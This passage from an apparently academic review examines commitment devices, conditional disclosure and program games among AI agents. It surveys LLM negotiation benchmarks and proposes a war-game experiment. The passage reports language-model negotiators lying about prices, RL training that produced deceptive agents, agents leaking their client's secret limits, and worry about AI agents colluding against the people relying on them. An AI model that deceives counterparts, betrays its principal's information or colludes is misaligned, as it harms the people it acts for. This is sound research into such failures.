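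Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled a population in which the more successful types spread, as Duclaux and colleagues did with hand-written programs. Honest and deceptive types could each become stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Hutter found that transparent learners failed to reach cooperative equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when they ignored how their opponent learns, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the finding without that condition.

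Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write a program in response to another agent's code and then improve it using test results and error messages. In three games where both agents always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best joint outcome. In one of these games, some combinations of actions gave each player a payoff of −30, whereas the best gave each 11. Results were unstable in a harder task that required two agents to collect food together. The paper reports no comparison with other methods.

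This tests whether a model can respond to another agent's code, but not whether it can make a conditional commitment. The finished program does not read the other agent's code when it runs, so it would behave the same way if the other agent switched programs. The agents also had no reason to exploit each other. Lin and colleagues justify exchanging full code by citing settings where agents have no incentive to deceive, or where one system trains by playing against itself.

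*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses a language model to interpret strategies written in ordinary prose. The model could match two strategies with similar conditions even if their wording differed, which Tennenholtz's program cannot do. But the commitment would be only as reliable as the model's interpretation of it.

All these experiments use games without private types. They can test whether agents understand and respond to each other's policies, but not whether an agent can reveal its policy while keeping its private information hidden.

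### Deciding what to disclose

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) study private information without any special devices. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knows more about demand for the product. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain, before counting the cost of delay.

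Delay was the larger problem. The agents took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain to delay, depending on how patient they were. The equilibrium calculation assumes the same private information, so private information alone does not explain most of the delay. Proving the buyer's type might therefore recover less of the loss than making the agents bargain more efficiently.

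The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the best models never did. Such losses matter for the folk theorem, which assumes that no agent accepts less than its floor. The division of the gain depended on the model's developer. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. The buyers in this study had no way to prove their information or to make its disclosure conditional.

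*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) examines how often agents give away a secret. Seventeen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each negotiated for a simulated person in 1,435 scenarios, such as refunds and medical bills. The agent knew the worst terms the person would accept. Models revealed this limit in 2 to 80 per cent of scenarios. In one case, a company offered a 140-dollar credit. The agent asked for 165 dollars but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least 145, and the company then paid exactly 145.

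Liu measured the effect of such a disclosure by adding one sentence stating the agent's limit to its first message. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal available, the average result fell by about 0.3 for the two models tested. This comparison includes only cases in which the agent reached a deal both with and without the added sentence and had not already revealed its limit. The other side followed a script that always exploited the information. Language models often fail to do so, as Liu notes, citing *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), so disclosure may reduce the agent's result less against them.

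Agents can also do worse by disclosing too little. In the benchmark, a customer who shows a receipt for a recent purchase gets a better offer. A simple rule-based agent that shared useful evidence, kept its limit secret and escalated disputes when necessary succeeded in 92 per cent of scenarios. Agents that gradually conceded but never shared evidence or escalated succeeded in at most 15 per cent. Liu also gave one language model instructions from an earlier benchmark that were designed to keep agents loyal. The model breached its duties less often, but the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

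The evidence in these scenarios works somewhat like partial disclosure, because an agent can benefit from showing a receipt without revealing its limit. But the other side's response is fixed in advance, and the agent cannot demand a commitment before showing anything.

Telling models what to keep secret helps only a little. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents negotiated with both public and private information. Instructions stating which information was private reduced the share that leaked by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a party game in which players must identify an outsider without giving away a secret. The models could identify the outsider but revealed so much that they still lost. Altering the model's internal activity increased concealment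 more than giving it instructions did.

These results support keeping the secret outside the language model until the other side has met the conditions. An agent with the secret in its prompt may reveal it in conversation, whatever the terms of its commitment device.

Agents may also lie about their information. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for an item described $1.95 as a fair price. Both the buyer and the seller were instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the same study, reinforcement learning aimed at better bargaining results produced deceptive agents in several training set-ups. The theory predicts such behaviour when lying benefits an agent and nobody can check the claim.

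*Verification Required* (2026) comes closer to verifiable types with MixTalk, a test of how language models communicate when the other side can verify some claims but not others. It focuses on how credible information persuades the listener, not on what the listener commits to in return. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies how much truthful information the agents receive. This separates the effect of information from the effect of lying, but the agents do not decide what to disclose.

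Of these studies, Bottazzi and Park's test of agents negotiating on behalf of an inventor comes closest to conditional disclosure. The agents disclosed much less when a check of the secure hardware failed, but this condition concerned the environment where they negotiated, not what the other agent had committed to do. No agent in these studies could disclose its information in exchange for a commitment.

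### An experiment that would combine all three

A limited search turned up no experiment that combines binding commitments, verifiable types and disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment. The smallest one that would count could use the war game in which country 1 gains 0.15 by attacking country 2's weak point and loses 0.2 by attacking the wrong place. One army in five would be strong, which is too few for any single split of the territory to prevent war. Two language models would play the countries:

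1. A server draws the strength of country 2's army and the location of its weak point, and stores both.
2. Both agents submit their devices to the server at the same time, as short programs.
3. The server releases country 2's true type to country 1's device only if that device meets country 2's conditions.
4. The server carries out the actions that the devices choose, so neither agent can back out.

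The agreed devices are those described earlier for the war game. Country 1 expects 0.62 if it submits its agreed device and 0.52 if it submits any other.

Three further versions of the experiment would each remove one ability. The theory predicts that an agent could then gain by leaving the agreement or lying:

| Version | Who gains by deviating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full conditional disclosure | Nobody | None |
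| Country 1's commitment is not binding | Country 1, by attacking once it knows the location | At least 0.15 |
| Country 2 states its own type, and nobody checks it | A weak country 2, by claiming to be strong | 0.40 |
| Country 2's type goes to country 1 whatever device it submits | Country 1, by refusing the agreement, fighting and attacking | 0.05 |

Models might cooperate because their developers trained them to be agreeable, even in a version where cheating would increase their payoff, so observing cooperation would not be enough to test the theory. The experiment should reward one agent only for its own payoff and give it many attempts to find a better device while the other side keeps to the agreed one. The results would support the theory if that agent finds a profitable deviation in each of the three reduced versions but not in the full one. In a harder test, both agents would write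 their own devices without being told the agreed ones.

The smallest predicted gain is 0.05. If the agents play as intended, detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power would take about 160 encounters with each choice, far fewer than the number of negotiations Liang and Xu ran.

The agents should also be able to exchange messages before they submit their devices, and country 2's agent should know its own type, as it would in practice. If country 2's agent mentions the weak point in conversation, its device can no longer protect that information. In Liu's benchmark, four of the 17 models revealed their limit in more than half of all scenarios.

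## Which agreement would the agents settle on, and who could lose by it?

In the experiment proposed above, one side always keeps to the agreed device. Real agents would first have to settle on a device, and the folk theorem provides no way to choose among its many equilibria.

In the war game, a strong country 2 expects 0.6 from fighting, and country 1 expects 0.2 from fighting it. Any share for country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better than war for both sides, though one side only breaks even at each endpoint. If country 2 is weak, the range is 0.2 to 0.4. Devices can sustain any agreement that gives country 2 a share in the first range if it is strong and a share in the second if it is weak.

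Suppose country 1 submits the device for the agreement it likes best, which gives country 2 a share of 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 2 submits the device for its own favourite agreement, which gives it 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. The two devices belong to different equilibria, so they reject each other, as in the sale where each side wanted a different split. Country 2 therefore discloses nothing, and the countries go to war.

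Cleverer devices would not have helped this pair, because of a limit that *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) derives for any two equilibria. In country 1's favourite equilibrium, a strong country 2 gets 0.6 and cannot gain by switching devices. It therefore earns at most 0.6 if it instead uses a device to demand 0.8 against country 1's device. By the same reasoning, country 1 earns on average at most the 0.4 it gets in country 2's favourite equilibrium. These limits equal the payoffs of war. If the two sides had demanded 0.65 and 0.75 instead, with the same gap for a weak country 2, they would still have lost at least half of what peace could save.

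The countries could talk before they submit their devices, but they may not agree on what counts as an improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) makes this point about folk theorems in general. In the game of chicken, a coin toss to decide who swerves looks fair. But if each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will accept the toss. Even a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to claim that they do.

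### Agents with different standards of fairness

The countries could look for the fairest agreement, but there is more than one reasonable standard of fairness. One is to give country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, and another is to divide the savings from peace equally. With the numbers used so far, both happen to give a strong country 2 a share of 0.7. If country 1's cost of war were 0.3 instead of 0.1, country 2's share would still be 0.7 under the first standard but would be 0.8 under the second.

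Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when developers train agents separately to follow different standards. Two agents collected coins on a grid. They had to step on some coins together to take them, and these joint coins benefited one agent more than the other. Each agent could also take coins of its own colour by itself. Always taking the joint coins gave the highest total benefit. A standard that penalises inequality lets the less favoured agent sometimes take a coin of its own colour without retaliation.

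The table shows how well pairs of agents did, where 0 means that cooperation failed completely and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards:

| | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

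Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mixed pairs. A likely reason is that the less favoured agent in that pair took coins that it considered its fair share, and its partner punished it for taking them. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents in this game mistook a different standard of fairness for defection. The devices in the folk theorem are designed to treat a different standard as defection.

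The agents in the last row and column could follow either standard. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following the other standard, it chose again at random between the two. It punished only behaviour that fitted neither. Making one agent in the failed pair flexible in this way raised the pair's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible.

A flexible agent ends up following the standard of any partner that accepts only one. A developer who expects flexible opponents therefore does best to build a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents may fail to agree. These experiments used small networks that knew each other's payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how current language models would bargain, but the trade-off between flexibility and stubbornness does not depend on the size of the network.

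### Renegotiating after a mismatch

Agents could also plan for a mismatch in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the players play that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever would have happened without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery that awards the territory to each side with its probability of winning the war. In the war game, the lottery would be worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to country 1, so each would avoid its losses from fighting.

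DiGiovanni and colleagues put this idea into programs that can read each other. Each program contains a default program, which bargains as its player otherwise would, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It then works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, play the default against it.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
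3. Apply both players' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same result, play this player's part of it. If they differ, do what the default would have done.

Their example is a meeting that two AI assistants have to schedule. If both choose slot 1, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and nobody gets anything. Each person may submit an assistant that never yields, thinking the other's will probably give way. If both do this, the meeting does not take place. If both assistants also have the rule "if we choose different slots, meet in slot 3", each person gets 1.

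This seems to move the problem from choosing a slot to choosing a rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program specify a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. If the sets don't overlap, the default stands.

A program's set can also depend on how the other program chooses its set. Without this, offering slot 3 could hurt the first player, because the selection rule might pick slot 3 against an opponent that would have accepted something better for that player. A conditional set can leave out slot 3 against such opponents and include it where it does no harm.

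The main theorem concerns the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for both people in the scheduling game. Under the theorem's assumptions, a player loses nothing by also accepting certain outcomes that raise the other player's payoff only to this minimum. Because these additional outcomes give the other player no more than the minimum, they give it no reason to demand more. If both players accept such outcomes, both are guaranteed at least the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to do any better than this.

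The theorem does not assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium or have correct beliefs about each other, but it has other conditions:

- Everyone knows all the payoffs.
- The programs can read each other's code exactly and recognise a program that renegotiates.
- Each player is certain that the other's program will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the outcomes described above.
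- A player who is indifferent between renegotiating and not doing so chooses to renegotiate.
- Adding outcomes that both players like at least as much as the current choice never makes the selection rule pick something worse for either of them.

The players must also use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language, and argue that the players have no reason to fight over which rule to use, because any advantage from one rule can be reproduced under another by changing the sets.

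In the war game, however, the guarantee protects neither country. Every peaceful division of the territory is efficient, including those that give one country everything, so each side's lowest efficient payoff is 0. Even if the countries considered only divisions at least as good for both as war, the lowest payoffs would be 0.6 for a strong country 2 and 0.2 for country 1, which they already get by fighting. The guarantee helps when there are few efficient outcomes and all of them leave each player something, as in the scheduling game. The countries could still both choose the lottery to replace war, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

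The theorem also takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. Suppose country 1 would concede 0.75 to a strong country 2 to avoid a war. If country 1 learns that its opponents always renegotiate to 0.7, it no longer has a reason to concede 0.75. A country 2 that had profited from the threat of war would then be worse off, and might prefer not to be known for renegotiating.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to leave such bargaining advantages intact. In their version of chicken, each driver gets −9 if both dare, 5 for daring alone, 1 for swerving alone and 3 if both swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, so player 2 would never normally do it. The players commit to play the game with tokens first, then act on the result. If player 1's token is "dare" and player 2's is "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 in return, so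 they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both tokens are "dare", a lottery makes both players dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice and should play the same way, but no outcome is worse for either of them and most are better. A player who expects to win and one who expects a crash can both accept the token game. Conflict becomes less harmful but no less frequent, since both may still choose "dare". In experiments with randomly generated games, such improvements were possible much more often when payments were allowed than with earlier methods. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to an outsider who decides which game others will play. For example, the operator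 of a negotiation platform could compare two sets of rules without predicting which equilibrium the users will reach.

None of this yet covers private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case to future work, although they expect the ideas behind conditional disclosure to make it possible. Country 2's chance of winning is private, so the programs cannot set up the lottery unless country 2 discloses its strength. But its device withholds that information when the two sides' demands clash, which is when they need the lottery.

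The device would therefore need a second condition for disclosure. It could disclose country 2's type to a device that rejects its preferred share, as long as that device is bound to accept the lottery and leave the weak point alone. The folk theorem does not rule out such a device. But DiGiovanni and colleagues note that if one side submits its program first, its willingness to renegotiate could itself reveal private information. For example, a country that readily accepts a replacement for war may look weak.

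### Devices that the other side cannot read

Two agents may want the same agreement and still fail to reach it because they cannot check each other's devices. Suppose country 1's agent is a neural network that would always hand over the agreed share and never attack the weak point. If country 2 cannot confirm this from the network's parameters, its device keeps the inspectors out, and both countries suffer a war that neither wanted. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate.

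They reply that programs which respond to behaviour reduce the need for coordination. SIRBot, their simulation-based program, can cooperate with a partner whose code looks nothing like its own. But its developers still have to agree on several things:

- **The terms.** SIRBot compares its partner's action with one exact target. If one country's program has a target share of 0.70 and the other's has 0.69, each punishes the other.
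- **The interface.** Each program must be able to run the other and get separate answers about what it discloses and what it does.
- **The random draws.** Both programs must read the same draws at each level of simulation.
- **The order of checks.** As described earlier, SIRBot sometimes punishes a partner that would have cooperated but runs its own checks before disclosing.

A mismatch in targets can be worse between two copies of SIRBot than between the abstract devices, because SIRBot discloses its agent's type when either of the first two draws is below ε, even if the targets differ. If ε is 0.01, country 2 would reveal its type in about 2 per cent of encounters and still get no deal.

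The reply is therefore right about how developers write their programs, but the agents still have to agree on terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves say that agents will have to coordinate on the target or be flexible about it. For example, SIRBot could accept any share above a minimum instead of one exact share. If country 2's minimum were 0.65 and country 1's maximum were 0.75, the programs could settle on 0.70. But country 2 could then get 0.75 by raising its minimum to 0.75, and country 1 has a similar reason to lower its maximum. If both do this, their demands no longer overlap.

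The interface and the random draws should be easier to settle, because neither side gains much from one standard over another. Developers who would never agree on how to divide a territory could still agree on a format for devices. This would prevent the failures that happen even though both sides want the same terms.

### Who could lose from an agreement

Conditional disclosure can harm an agent that benefits from its opponent's ignorance. Suppose four in five armies are strong. Country 1 then does best by offering 0.6 to everyone, and there is never a war. A weak country 2 gets 0.6, although it could win only 0.2 by fighting. As before, a strong country 2 stays silent to avoid revealing its weak point, so country 1 can't tell from silence that a country is weak.

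Conditional devices remove this protection. Suppose that under the agreed device, country 2 gets 0.65 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak. Every strong country 2 submits the device, so a country 2 that refuses now reveals that it is weak, as silence does in unraveling. A weak country 2 that refuses can expect an offer of at most 0.2, so it submits the device too.

| | Without devices | With conditional disclosure | Change |
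|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong country 2** | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| **Weak country 2** | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| **Country 1, on average** | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |

In this example, no wars would happen even without the devices, so the devices only change who gets the territory. A weak country 2 gets less, while a strong country 2 and country 1 get more. Country 2's average share falls from 0.60 to 0.57, so if it did not yet know its own strength, it would prefer that nobody had the devices. When strong armies are rarer and country 1 makes low offers, a weak country 2 has no extra territory to lose, and disclosure can prevent wars.

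Commitment can also hurt an agent by making threats credible. The harshest punishment, which sets each agent's floor in the folk theorem, may be one that nobody would carry out without a binding device. In the original war game, with strong and weak armies equally likely, country 1 could threaten to fight and also to attack one of the two possible weak points at random. Country 1 would not normally make this attack, because it would lower its own payoff by 0.025 on average. But the attack would also lower country 2's payoff by 0.075 on average, and a strong country 2's floor from 0.6 to 0.525. An agreement that gives country 2 0.55 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak can then be an equilibrium, although both types of country 2 would do better if no devices existed. Country 2 cannot avoid this by declining to commit, because country 1's device would carry out the punishment in that case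 too.

Country 2 can also make threats. For example, threatening to reject every offer lowers country 1's floor to 0.4. Which side can bind itself first may therefore matter more than which has the stronger army. If country 2 can publish a binding demand for 0.79 before country 1 acts, and country 1 knows that country 2's army is strong, country 1 does best to give in. If both sides rush to publish such demands, they end up at war.

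Whether better commitment devices reduce conflict thus depends on how agents use them. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) presents several conditions that must hold for technical work to reduce conflict between AGIs (AI systems with general abilities), and surveys when they hold.

People outside the agreement can also lose, because "efficient" refers only to the payoffs of the agents in the game. In the earlier example, two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids. Their bids add up to one third on average without disclosure, and to almost nothing under the agreement that conditional disclosure allows. An auctioneer who collects the bids would lose nearly all of this income. But if the firms would have spent the money on lobbying or duplicated research, the agreement saves resources and may harm nobody.

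Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion, which is similar because the agents would gain at the expense of the people who rely on them to check one another. But the same abilities could prevent wars and other damaging disputes, so a reason to limit those abilities in one setting need not apply in another.
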